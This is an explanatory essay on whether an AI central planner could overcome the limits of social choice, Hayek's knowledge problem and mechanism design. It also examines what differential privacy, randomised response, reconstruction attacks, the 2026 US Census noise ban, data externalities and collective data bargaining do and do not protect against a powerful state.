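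An AI decision system also ignores whatever its designers did not measure, and a more powerful system will sacrifice more of it. Kasy gives the example of employment agencies that use software to raise the share of their proposed matches that end in a job. If jobseekers lose money by refusing a match, the software may raise that share by placing skilled people in jobs far below their abilities. Observing how people behave may correct the weights a system gives to the outcomes it already measures, but Kasy argues that it can't add outcomes that nobody measures. More is probably measurable now than when he wrote, because AI can read millions of letters of complaint. But measures tend to become less reliable once rewards or decisions depend on them. For example, when schools reward teachers for test scores, the teachers teach to the test.

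### Two readers and one book

Even a planner who could measure welfare perfectly may be unable to respect both personal liberty and unanimous preference. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from a modest idea of liberty. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them, even if most of your neighbours would like them white. "Paretian" refers to the Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, that society should prefer whatever everyone prefers (Arrow's condition 2).

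Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) presents Sen's example, which involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, as a problem for a social planner. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would rather see Prude forced to read it. Prude wants nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |
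| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |

The choice between Lewd reading and nobody reading affects only Lewd's own reading. He wants to read, so the planner ranks "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads". The choice between Prude reading and nobody reading affects only Prude's own reading. He doesn't want to read, so the planner ranks "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by unanimity the planner must rank it higher. The ranking is now circular, because "Prude reads" beats "Lewd reads", which beats "nobody reads", which beats "Prude reads". Whichever of the three the planner chooses, it must either overrule a man about his own reading or deny both men an outcome they prefer.

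Being able to compare the two men's welfare does not remove this conflict. A planner that knew exactly how much pleasure and disgust each outcome would cause could choose the one with the highest total, but it would still violate one of the two principles. Less information would make liberty easier to respect here. A planner that knew only what each man wanted to read himself would let Lewd read and leave Prude alone. The conflict arises when the planner also learns and counts what each man wants for the other.

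One reply is that the two men can sign a contract in which Prude agrees to read the book and Lewd agrees not to. Both would be happier, and neither would have lost any rights. But somebody would have to check that Prude was actually reading, which is an unpleasant thing to ask of a liberal state. The philosopher Robert Nozick preferred to keep rights out of the social ranking. In his view, each person decides the matters that belong to them, and society ranks only the options that remain. This protects liberty but gives up the requirement that society always choose what everyone prefers. A central AI could follow Nozick's rule, but its designers would have to decide whether to give up that requirement, and more information about Lewd and Prude wouldn't settle the question.

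### Hayek and the AI planner

Even if the designers have settled on an objective, the system still needs to know what people want, what they can do and what resources are available. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority could gather this knowledge, because it exists only in scattered and often contradictory pieces. When tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know whether a mine has flooded or someone has found a new use for the metal. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, summarises Hayek's argument in a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate.

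Hayek's argument is about more than collecting facts. Circumstances may change before a central office can respond, and people often cannot put what they know into words. Markets also create knowledge, as when a shopkeeper tries out a new product and finds that people will buy it.

Later critics of planning often focused more on computation. *Google as God* (Helbing, 2013) argued that all the computers in the world could never optimise a society in real time, since supercomputers could not even do this for the traffic lights of a large city. This argument has become less convincing, and *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) concedes much of this even though it defends the price system. For an economy with ten billion variables, in which costs and outputs rise in strict proportion, an older mathematical bound implies roughly 10³⁵ operations, which would take about three billion years on a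 computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second. The best recent bound reduces this to around six days.

Ova argues that real economies are harder to plan because they contain fixed costs and things that come only in whole units, such as power stations. No known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly. The plan must also allow for droughts, strikes and other uncertain events, each of which multiplies the number of variables. But Ova accepts that markets don't find the exact optimum either. The useful comparison is therefore between the market's approximation and an AI's, and the difficulty of perfect planning doesn't show that the AI's would be worse.

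Some socialists hope that AI could now outperform markets for everyone's benefit. Acemoglu doubts that AI could do all the necessary computing, and replies that even if it could, it would give a central authority too much power. The famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s happened because Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible, rather than because he miscalculated. Acemoglu adds that even an all-powerful language model could not handle the kind of knowledge Hayek was concerned with, which by its nature "cannot enter into statistics".

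The famine is strong evidence against giving better information to a ruler like Stalin, but weaker evidence against giving it to an AI that rules by itself and really aims at people's good. The point about unrecorded knowledge applies to both, but AI has weakened it. AI systems have learned to translate and to recognise faces from examples, though nobody could write down all the rules for doing either, so they can pick up some unspoken knowledge if it leaves traces in the data. They can't learn in this way what a shopkeeper knows but has never acted on, or what customers will discover they like only after trying it.

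Ova makes a related objection about an AI planner's data. The planner would learn what people want mostly from records of what they bought with limited money. If it abolished prices, people would stop producing these records, and its knowledge would gradually go out of date. Ova presents this as an argument, not a theorem, and says that a way of learning preferences without binding budgets would defeat it. The objection applies to an AI that replaces markets completely. Most systems that governments are likely to build would set taxes, allocate benefits or issue licences while people kept shopping and producing the data.

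Prices also don't convey some of the knowledge that a humane ruler would need. In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, Gogoll (2026) describes a software developer who knows that a temporary store keeps people's data for 72 hours after they delete it. She considers this a technical compromise, and the managers who might see it as a privacy problem don't know about it. Gogoll argues that nothing like the price system gathers such knowledge. The same seems true of what a clerk learns by noticing that claimants are too frightened to report a change in their income. The market, Hayek's alternative to central planning, would not bring this observation to anyone who could act on it.

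Acemoglu argues that private business may also centralise information if a few companies build the AI models from which most people get it. He concludes that Hayek's goal of decentralisation may now require regulation, although Hayek's followers usually drew the opposite lesson.

### Why people mislead a planner

People may have reason to lie when a planner asks them for what it needs to know. Suppose a town is considering a footbridge that would cost £100,000. A thousand residents would each get £150 of benefit from it, so the town should build it. If the town charges people in proportion to the benefit they report, each resident will be tempted to report a very small benefit, because one report hardly affects whether the bridge goes ahead. If the bridge is free to residents, anyone who wants it has a reason to exaggerate.

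Economists call the study of such problems mechanism design. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, defined a mechanism as a game in which people send messages to each other or to a centre, and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. The designer must choose a rule that works even when everyone sends the message that suits them best.

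Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s how hard this is when people report rankings. Their theorem concerns rules that use no chance, allow people any ranking, and let each of at least three outcomes win for some set of reports. Any such rule either makes one person a dictator or sometimes rewards a person for misreporting. Suppose 100 residents vote on what to do with an empty building:

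| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Clinic | Library | Car park |
| 40 | Library | Clinic | Car park |
| 15 | Car park | Library | Clinic |

If everyone votes honestly and the option with the most votes wins, the town gets a clinic. If the 15 motorists pretend to want a library, it wins by 55 to 45, and they avoid the outcome they like least. Another voting rule might remove this opportunity to gain by pretending, but it would create others.

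Designers can avoid the theorem's conclusion by dropping one of its assumptions. If everyone's preferences fall steadily on either side of a favourite tax rate, the planner can choose the median of the reported favourites, and nobody gains by lying. The planner can also use payments. Segal (2006), in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, considers a single object that should go to whichever of two people values it more. If one of them has to pay whatever value he announces, he will understate it. If the winner instead pays the loser's announced value, as in the auction William Vickrey devised, neither can gain by lying.

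Whether more generous citizens would solve the problem depends on what form their generosity takes. In *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) study people who act so that each person gets the best result that everyone else's choices together can give them. This behaviour produces cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game in which two selfish players both end up worse off. But suppose that people may have any strict ranking of the outcomes, and that the planner must never choose an outcome when everyone prefers the same alternative. The only rules the planner can then reliably put into effect among such altruists are dictatorial. With three or more selfish people who know one another's preferences, some non-dictatorial rules do work, such as letting one person choose which of the others will decide. Savva and colleagues acknowledge that other models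 of altruism have given more encouraging results, but their theorem means that a planner can't treat goodwill as a substitute for knowing what people want.

Compulsion can sometimes substitute for information that a planner lacks. Ova cites a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an object. When it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit both, no scheme can bring about every worthwhile sale if it must leave both people free to refuse, give neither a reason to lie, and run without a subsidy. A government that can force people to take part may avoid this limit. The right to walk away can therefore reduce efficiency, which gives a planner who cares only about efficiency a reason to remove it.

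These theorems assume that the planner depends on what people tell it. An AI that inferred the value of the footbridge from residents' phone locations would not have to ask them, though they might change their behaviour in response. For example, a widow who knows that the benefits office reads her bank records can ask her son to bring cash. But this takes more trouble than leaving a line blank on a form, and it only works if she knows what data the system uses. Better inference would therefore reduce the advantage of misreporting, though it probably wouldn't eliminate it.

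### "Privacy-preserving" in economics

Economists used the term "privacy-preserving" decades before computer scientists gave it its current meaning, and they meant something much weaker. Jordan (1982), in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, applies it to any process in which each person responds to a proposal based only on their own tastes and possessions. This definition does not limit how much a person must disclose. Everyone could send the centre a complete description of their tastes and the process would still qualify, because each description depends only on the sender's own information.

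The definition let economists ask how much communication an efficient economy needs. Suppose an announcer proposes a price for each good and a set of trades. Each person accepts if the proposed trade is the best they can afford at those prices. If everyone accepts, the allocation is efficient, meaning nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Segal shows that with N people and L goods, the announcement needs N(L − 1) numbers. For a thousand people and fifty goods, that is 49,000 numbers (49 relative prices and 48,951 quantities), whereas fully describing everyone's preferences would require infinitely many.

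Hurwicz, together with Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, showed that no privacy-preserving process can guarantee efficient results with fewer numbers than the price system uses, and Jordan proved that under somewhat stronger conditions only the price system can do it with so few. These results assume that goods are divisible, that people like a mixture of two bundles at least as much as the worse of them, and, in the basic version, that nobody's consumption affects anyone else. They also assume that no one ends up worse off than if they had refused to trade, and that the messages vary smoothly as people's circumstances change. Economists later extended the main result to public goods and to cases where one person's consumption affects others, as Segal (2007) notes, though with a public good each person may need a separate price. The count covers only what people need to check a proposed allocation,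 and finding that allocation may take much longer.

Jordan's proof doesn't show that prices are the best way to reach every social goal. He also considers a planner who maximises a particular sum of everyone's welfare, again leaving nobody worse off than before. This planner needs at least NL numbers, or 50,000 in the example. The extra thousand numbers matter in theory, but a modern computer could easily handle them. Any strong case against the planner here has to rest on the difficulty of getting honest numbers or on what the planner might do with them.

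When goods come in whole units, the advantage of prices can disappear. Nisan and Segal show in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that dividing L items efficiently between two people can require a price for every possible bundle. That is 2ᴸ − 1 prices, or more than a billion for thirty items. Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren treat a related problem as a formal version of Hayek's argument in *Economic efficiency requires interaction* (2019). They prove that in some auctions, getting close to an efficient result takes exponentially more communication if everyone reports once than if people can respond to one another. This is less of a problem for an AI that can hold a long conversation with every citizen than for a planner who sends out a single questionnaire.

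Sometimes a planner hardly needs to ask people what they want. In an example adapted from Segal, each of a million residents has an independent 60 per cent chance of valuing street lighting at £1, and otherwise doesn't care about it. Its total value to residents will almost certainly be about £600,000. If it costs £500,000, the planner can install it without consulting anyone. To prove by prices that the lighting was worthwhile, the planner would have to identify 500,000 people willing to pay £1 each. Central authority does best in cases like this, where it can rely on an average and no individual's answer matters much.

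Segal also discusses privacy in the ordinary sense. If everyone reported to a trusted mediator who announced only the final decision, people would learn nothing about each other beyond what the decision revealed. An ideal central AI would be such a mediator. It would protect the widow's privacy from her neighbours but would itself know everything about her. Segal says one reason to avoid full disclosure is that the designer might misuse the information, and a simple example of a sale shows what such misuse could cost.

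### Private information as bargaining power

In a simple example, a seller has a good that costs nothing to produce and that buyers can't get elsewhere. Half the buyers value it at 10 and half at 6. If the seller can tell them apart, it charges each buyer their full value and takes all the gains from trade. Without that information, it has to set one price. At 10, only half buy, so the seller earns an average of 5 per buyer. At 6, everyone buys and the seller earns 6 per buyer. The seller therefore charges 6, and buyers who value the good at 10 keep 4 each.

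Now let the lower value be 4. A price of 4 would earn the seller 4 per buyer, but a price of 10 still earns 5. The seller charges 10 and the other buyers go without.

| Buyers' values | Does the seller know who is who? | Price | Seller's average takings | Buyers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 6 | Yes | 10 or 6 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 and 6 | No | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 and 4 | Yes | 10 or 4 | 7 | 0 |
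| 10 and 4 | No | 10 | 5 | 0 |

With values of 10 and 6, privacy moves money from the seller to the buyers without preventing any worthwhile sales. With values of 10 and 4, no buyer gains from privacy, the seller loses 2 on average, and half of the worthwhile sales don't happen. In general, if a share q of buyers have the high value H and the rest have the low value L, a seller who can't tell them apart chooses the low price only when L is greater than qH. If three-quarters of the buyers valued the good at 10 and the rest at 6, the seller would charge 10, because 0.75 × 10 is 7.5, which is more than 6. So privacy benefits a buyer only if the seller can't distinguish her from enough other people who value the good less.

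A ruler who controls something people need, such as permits to run a shop, is in much the same position as the seller, and might demand money, unpaid work or public displays of loyalty in return. A ruler who knows how much each shopkeeper would put up with before closing the shop can demand that much from each. Having to make the same demand of everyone may leave some shopkeepers with something to spare, which they could use to support one another or an opposition.

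The seller who charges 6 doesn't know which buyer is which, but it still knows that half of them value the good at 10 and half at 6. Data externalities can also weaken the buyers' privacy over time.

Hiding the pattern as well might not help. Suppose the seller thinks the lower value is equally likely to be 6 or 4. A price of 10 still earns 5. A price of 6 earns 6 if the lower value is 6 and 3 if it is 4, for an average of 4.5, while a price of 4 earns 4, so the seller charges 10. If the lower value is 6, the buyers who value the good at 10 lose the 4 they would have kept had the seller known this. Keeping a ruler ignorant of the population may still make it harder for the ruler to stay in power, but it doesn't reliably lighten the ruler's demands.

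All of this assumes a seller who wants to gain as much as possible. A benevolent planner who knew every buyer's value could give the good away, leaving buyers with an average gain of 8 or 7, and could also use the information to find people who needed extra help. Privacy would then have no value as bargaining power, because the planner wouldn't be bargaining. People who don't know which kind of ruler they will get may still want privacy, much as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. In return, they give up the help that a good ruler could have given them and the sales that a selfish one never makes.

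### What more data would change

A planner with more data would depend less on what people chose to report. Records that people can't easily alter would leave less room for the strategic lying that Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed most voting rules can't rule out. They would also spare people from describing their wishes about a billion possible bundles. Faster computers and better algorithms have already weakened the claim that nobody could process so much information. On these points, the hope for AI planning has become more reasonable since Hayek wrote.

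Data would help less with comparisons between people. Medical records and rent arrears are good evidence that the widow would suffer more than a homeowner from losing £10, and a planner that used such evidence could avoid the deadlock that Arrow found. But someone would still have to decide how much her suffering should count, and whether to include foreigners, future generations or animals in the sum. The planner also couldn't work out from a complete file on Lewd and Prude whether to put liberty above unanimity. No file contains the knowledge that people have yet to create by trying something new, and a planner that left them little room to try things would have less new knowledge to collect.

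Limits on data can preserve some of the bargaining power that people have when a ruler can't tell them apart, but they have much less effect on the ruler's choice of goals. If the people who control the system value a pound for a widow half as much as a pound for themselves, keeping her bank records private will not change that.

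## Mathematical privacy guarantees and what they leave exposed

Computer scientists have tried to measure how much published statistics help a seller or a ruler tell people apart. Their best-known measure, differential privacy, dates from 2006. How much it protects people from a ruler depends on its exact definition.

### What epsilon measures

Let M be a procedure that takes a set of records, uses some element of chance, and produces an output such as a published total. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ in only one person's entry. M is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

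Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Under differential privacy, changing one person's record can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely. If ε is 0, nobody's record affects the output, so the output is useless. The factor is about 1.1 if ε is 0.1, and about 2.7 if ε is 1. If ε is 10, it exceeds 22,000, and the guarantee is very weak. A claim that a system uses differential privacy therefore means little without the value of ε.

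The parameter also limits how much a person's own record can change an observer's mind. Suppose an official thinks there is a one in ten chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a widow has an undeclared lodger. If ε is ln 3 (about 1.1), her record can at most triple those odds, to 3 to 9, or one in four. Other people's records may change the official's opinion of her much more, and the definition does not limit that.

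The values of ε add up. If an office publishes two results about the same people, each with an ε of 1, the guarantee for the pair may be as weak as an ε of 2. To keep the guarantee meaningful, the office has to fix a total in advance and stop answering questions when it reaches that total.

Differential privacy does not restrict what the benefits office may do with the records. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork, who co-invented differential privacy, explains that people usually lose privacy because someone failed to control who gets information, where it goes or how it is used. Differential privacy deals with a problem that remains even when those controls work. The office could pass the widow's exact file to the police and still publish tables that satisfy the definition.

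### Two coin flips

Randomised response, a survey method much older than differential privacy, shows how the guarantee works. Suppose a benefits office asks 10,000 claimants whether they have an undeclared lodger. Each claimant flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

A claimant with a lodger says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A claimant without one says "yes" with probability 1/4. The first probability is three times the second. For "no", the claimant without a lodger is three times as likely to give that answer, so ε is ln 3.

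Suppose 3,000 of the claimants have lodgers. The office can expect 3,000 × 3/4 + 7,000 × 1/4 = 4,000 people to say "yes". If r is the share who say "yes", the office estimates the true share as 2r − 1/2, which here gives 0.8 − 0.5, or 30 per cent. The coins typically cause an error of about 0.9 of a percentage point. The estimate is accurate enough to decide whether to change the rule on lodgers or how many inspectors to hire, even though every claimant can still deny having a lodger.

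The error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. It is nearly nine points with 100 claimants, so the method hides the habits of a small village fairly well, but it falls below 0.03 of a point with ten million. A national ruler who wants only averages so loses almost no accuracy by leaving everyone this kind of deniability.

Deniability also protects people less if the ruler doesn't need proof. Of the 4,000 people who say "yes", about 2,250, or 56 per cent, really have lodgers. A court might refuse to convict anyone on those odds, but a government that could search homes at will might search all 4,000, and it would find lodgers nearly twice as often as by searching at random.

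The office could also ask each person the question eleven times, with new coin tosses each time. If it took each person's more common answer, it would be right about 97 per cent of the time. A phone that answers for its owner can prevent this by storing its first answer and repeating it, but only if the phone's software serves the owner.

If claimants trusted the office with their true answers, it could count them and add noise once, to the total. At the same ε, a standard method gives a typical error of about 1.3 people, compared with about 87 people when everyone flips coins. Statisticians therefore have a strong reason to prefer that the office add the noise, although this gives claimants no protection against the office.

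### How totals reveal individuals

An office that publishes only totals, without adding noise, can still reveal one person's answer. Suppose it publishes the number of claimants in a street who have lodgers, and then the number among claimants under 80. If the widow is the only claimant there aged 80 or over, anyone can subtract the second number from the first and learn whether she has a lodger.

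Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that the danger goes far beyond such obvious cases. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result. Each person has a secret that is either "yes" or "no". The attacker already knows enough about people's ages, jobs and addresses to describe groups of them, and asks how many in each group have a "yes". The office gives only approximate answers.

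If there are 100 people and every answer is within 5 of the truth, an attacker can build a list of their secrets that is right about at least 80 of them. The attacker asks how many people in each possible group have the secret "yes", then finds any list of 100 secrets whose counts are all within 5 of the answers. Such a list can't have "no" for 11 people whose secret is "yes". One of the questions was about exactly those 11 people, and the office must have answered at least 6, because the true answer is 11. The list implies an answer of 0, which is more than 5 away. The same argument rules out 11 mistakes in the other direction, so the list is wrong about at most 20 people.

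Nobody could carry out this attack, because it takes 2¹⁰⁰ questions, or about 10³⁰. But Dinur and Nissim also found a practical attack, which asks about randomly chosen groups and uses a standard optimisation technique to find a suitable list. The number of questions it needs is roughly proportional to the number of people. However, it needs more accurate answers, with errors well below the square root of the number of people. For 10,000 people, the errors must be well below 100, or 1 per cent of the total.

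Researchers have made such attacks work. Members of Cohen's team recovered data from Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent reconstruction while adding less noise than the theory recommends. In 2018 the US Census Bureau carried out a larger attack on its own statistics, which led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census. Preventing reconstruction isn't enough to protect privacy. If an office answered questions using a random half of its records, nobody could recover most people's secrets, but the answers might expose everyone in that half.

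A ruler who already holds the records does not need to reconstruct them, so the result matters most where the law bars agencies from sharing records. Suppose the police may not see benefit files but may ask the benefits office for statistics. With enough precise answers, they could rebuild a large part of the files, and an AI agent could send the questions much faster than a clerk. A rule against sharing records would therefore also need to limit the sharing of statistics.

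### The ban on noise at the US Census Bureau

When a central office adds the noise, the people who run it can also stop adding noise. The US government did this on 4 June 2026 at two of its main statistical agencies, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) forbids noise in any statistics they publish. The agencies must instead make figures less detailed, for example by grouping ages into ranges, or withhold them as a last resort.

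The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns about whether the statistics were accurate and trustworthy. These concerns have some basis, since the same amount of noise distorts the figures for a village far more than those for a state. But less detailed figures also hurt small places. According to Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, expects the data for redrawing voting districts after the 2030 census to lose too much detail for most mapmakers to use.

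The permitted methods may not protect people very well. In TPM's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, Salil Vadhan, a computer scientist who advised the Bureau, said that people can often undo these methods. Johnson and Bowen add in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order restores something close to the 1980 census standards, which the Bureau's own simulated attacks had shown were inadequate.

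Publication has also slowed. The main annual survey of American households came out in October, six weeks late, and as of November the next batch had no release date. TPM's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* attributes the delays to the ban, though the survey's longtime head had also left.

The order affects only what the agencies publish. Coarser tables would leave researchers, local councils and opposition parties knowing less about small places, but the government's own records would stay as detailed as before. The department made this change by internal order, without a vote in Congress.

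### What other people's data reveal

Noise does not protect the widow from data externalities, and neither does keeping her own file secret. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how these externalities lower the price at which people give up their privacy.

In one model, a platform wants to predict some characteristic of each user and offers to buy users' data, which reveal that characteristic imperfectly. The information leaked about a user is the amount by which the data reduce the platform's average squared error in predicting the characteristic. This leak benefits the platform at the user's expense.

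Suppose removing all uncertainty about a widow would be worth £100 to a company and would cost her £120 in lost privacy. In the simplest version of the model, her own data remove half of the uncertainty, so they are worth £50 to the company, but she would want £60 for them. She doesn't sell, which is also the better outcome for the two of them together.

A second widow feels the same about privacy, and her characteristic has a correlation of 0.9 with the first widow's. If the second widow sells, the company removes 40.5 per cent of its uncertainty about the first without asking her. The first widow's own data would then remove only another 22.2 per cent. Refusing to sell therefore protects only 22.2 per cent of £120, or about £27, so she will accept £27. The second widow reasons in the same way.

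| | Characteristics unrelated | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Does each widow sell? | No | Yes, for about £27 |
| Uncertainty removed about each | None | 62.7 per cent |
| Each widow's gain or loss | £0 | −£49 |
| Company's gain per widow | £0 | £36 |

Each widow loses about £75 worth of privacy and receives £27. The company gains less than the widows lose, so the sale leaves the three of them worse off in total. Someone looking only at the price would conclude that the widows hardly cared about privacy.

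Each widow accepts £27 only because she expects the other to sell. If she expected the other to refuse, she would want £60. So both refusing is also a stable outcome, but Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets the outcome it prefers when several are possible.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the market for personal data works efficiently if the data of people who value privacy highly is unrelated to anyone else's. Otherwise the market can do so much harm that closing it would raise total welfare, and fairly weak correlations may be enough to cause this. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem. Setting a separate tax for each person could, but they consider this impractical. They propose an intermediary that would transform each person's data to remove what it reveals about others, though people would then have to trust the intermediary.

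A government that can demand data doesn't have to pay £27, but the same reasoning applies to resisting it. Once most people have complied, someone who refuses protects little of her privacy and may draw attention to herself.

Other people's data can also help someone. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) gives conditions for both cases. It finds that if everyone's judgement of a product contains the same error, a consumer can use other people's judgements to correct her own, while the seller learns nothing from them about her personal taste. A benevolent planner might similarly discover from other widows' claims that a badly worded form had misled all of them.

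Whether the effect is harmful also depends on how much power the user of the data has. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) finds that the externality disappears under perfect competition, because prices don't respond to what a seller believes about a buyer. A government has no competitors in its own territory, which suggests that its subjects are especially exposed. The paper also finds that customers do better with a personal right to control how their records are used to set their own prices than with either an unregulated market or a ban on disclosure, because the right preserves the uses that benefit them and prevents those that harm them. A claimant with a similar right could let the benefits office use her file to find money she was owed, but forbid it to use the file to cut her benefit. But she would need a court to enforce the right and some way to find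 out how the office had reached its decision.

### Kasy on collective protection

Consent rules mostly govern data collection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that they miss harm to people other than the person who consented to supply the data. It recommends limiting inference instead, and suggests three ways to do so: purpose limitation, removing the data that make the inference possible, and differential privacy.

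Kasy argues in *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?* that differential privacy serves the people who collect data better than the people the data describe. Collectors want everyone to take part, and differential privacy helps by assuring each person that taking part will almost certainly have no consequences for them. But the people described have a shared interest in nobody using the combined data against them.

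He imagines employers who want to avoid hiring people who will later have to care for children or parents. Applicants know this and keep quiet about their plans. A differentially private survey then makes it safe for each of them to answer, so they all do. Employers learn from the answers how care duties (Y) depend on publicly available facts (X), for example by estimating the coefficients β in the prediction Ŷ = Xβ. Differential privacy allows employers to learn these coefficients accurately because they describe the population. Employers can then apply them to every applicant, including any who refused to answer. All the applicants would have been better off if everyone had kept quiet, but no individual had a reason to.

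Kasy compares using differential privacy here to subsidising carbon emissions to compensate people for climate change. In *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, Kasy (2025) gives the similar case of a health insurer that learns to predict a disease and then refuses to insure anyone likely to have it. He calls individual property rights over data "toothless" against such harms, and he reads the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as granting such rights.

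The coin-flip survey could harm the widow in the same way. Suppose 1,000 of the claimants say they live alone, have large houses and use a lot of water, and 800 of these have lodgers. The office could use the randomised answers to estimate this 80% rate to within about three percentage points. It could then send an inspector to any widow who fits the same description, even if she never took part in the survey.

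Kasy is right about the mathematics. Differential privacy limits what people can learn about someone from that person's own record, but this harm comes from other people's records. The guarantee extends to groups, but it weakens quickly as they grow. For k people, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). With an ε of 0.1, the factor is about 1.5 for a family of four and about 22,000 for a hundred people. Differential privacy can therefore hide a household, and perhaps a small meeting, but not a social class.

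The harm depends on how well public facts predict private ones. Researchers have begun to test this with AI. If age and address reveal little about care duties, the coefficients won't help employers much. Kasy also overstates his case when he writes that differential privacy need not affect any later decision, because the noise it adds reduces accuracy, especially for small groups and complicated models.

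Kasy favours democratic control over data and objectives, and suggests exercising it through citizens' councils, whose members would be a representative random sample of the people affected. Members would be paid, have time and access to experts, and make binding decisions. A council of claimants could forbid the benefits office from predicting who has a lodger, however accurate the predictions were. An ordinary legislature could do the same, so Kasy's claim that only this form of control would work seems too strong. Any such body also depends on officials to carry out its decisions. A citizens' council might stop a democratic government from gradually misusing data, but a ruler who could ignore the courts could also ignore the council.

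### Bargaining over data

Both widows in the earlier example would gain if they could promise each other not to sell. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes organisations that would make such promises possible on a large scale. It focuses mainly on journalists, researchers and artists, but also calls for consumers and local communities to pool the data they generate. Trusted representatives would negotiate with AI companies, and with some state bodies, over what they could use the data for, what they had to report and how much they had to pay.

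Vincent and colleagues argue that because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition drives its price towards zero. AI makes it easier to extract value from public information, and people with the capital to act on it benefit most. They therefore doubt that making all information public would spread power. They prefer that representatives hold information for a group and release it on terms that suit its members.

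Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that groups bargaining over data would face several difficulties. Competition authorities might treat them as illegal cartels, so Vincent and colleagues ask governments to declare them lawful. The groups would need to know roughly what their data were worth, and researchers are still developing ways to estimate how much particular data contribute to a model. They would also have to persuade very large numbers of people to join. In a footnote, Vincent and colleagues admit that organised labour could also form cartels that are bad for markets.

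Data externalities make it even harder to organise an effective boycott. Suppose a union represents 99 per cent of a population of ten million, and the other 100,000 people sell their data. If the sellers are typical of the population, a company can use their true answers to estimate the rate of a trait that 30 per cent of people have, with a typical error of about 0.15 percentage points. A boycott of this kind therefore has to include almost everyone. Groups have more leverage when nobody else can supply what they have, as with new reporting or the records of patients with a rare disease.

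Bargaining also works only against someone who needs permission. A company that wants next year's journalism may have to negotiate, but a government can require tax returns by law. If a union kept its members' data in one place, a government could seize the whole collection at once.

### Who has to cooperate

Some techniques aim to keep personal data from reaching a central office at all. A phone can run an AI model itself, so its owner's questions and photographs never leave it. Federated learning extends this idea to training. A central server sends a model to many phones, and each phone calculates changes that would make the model fit its own data better. The phones send back these changes, not the data, and the server averages them, updates the model and repeats the process.

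The changes can reveal personal information, so designers may encrypt them in a way that lets the server read only their sum, or have each phone add noise to them. Even then, the operator ends up with a model of the population, as intended. If the widows' phones helped train a model to recognise undeclared lodgers, the benefits office could use that model without having seen any widow's data.

| Protection | What it can prevent | What it leaves exposed | Who has to cooperate |
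|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted messages, with keys only on the users' phones | Reading messages in transit | Often who contacts whom; messages on a seized phone | Makers of the phone and the messaging software |
| Processing on one's own device | Central collection of the original data | Whatever the device reports; its contents if police seize it | Makers of the device and its software |
| Federated learning | Central collection of the original data | Patterns in the population; sometimes personal details in the changes | Device makers and the operator of the server |
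| Noise added on the device | Certainty about one person's answer | Patterns in a large population | Makers of the device and its software |
| Noise added centrally | Reconstruction of records by outsiders | The office's exact records; patterns in the population | The office that holds the records |

Like encryption, on-device processing and federated learning protect people from a hostile government only while device makers stay independent of it. None of the protections in the table prevents a government from learning about the population by other means.

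In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025) want machine-learning researchers to work on protections that citizens could use against governments, including elected ones. They ask for better privacy methods, explanations of AI decisions that courts could rely on, and tools that people could use without anyone's permission, such as software that alters a face in a photograph so that recognition systems fail. They also propose tamper-resistant logs containing a cryptographic proof for each decision, so that journalists and campaigners could check whether an agency had followed its own privacy rules.

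They argue that strong privacy guarantees make each record a government adds less statistically informative, which limits what it gains from mass surveillance. The coin-flip survey shows that this loss of information barely affects national averages. It has a larger effect on answers about small groups, and a government looking for the organisers of a protest would ask many such questions.

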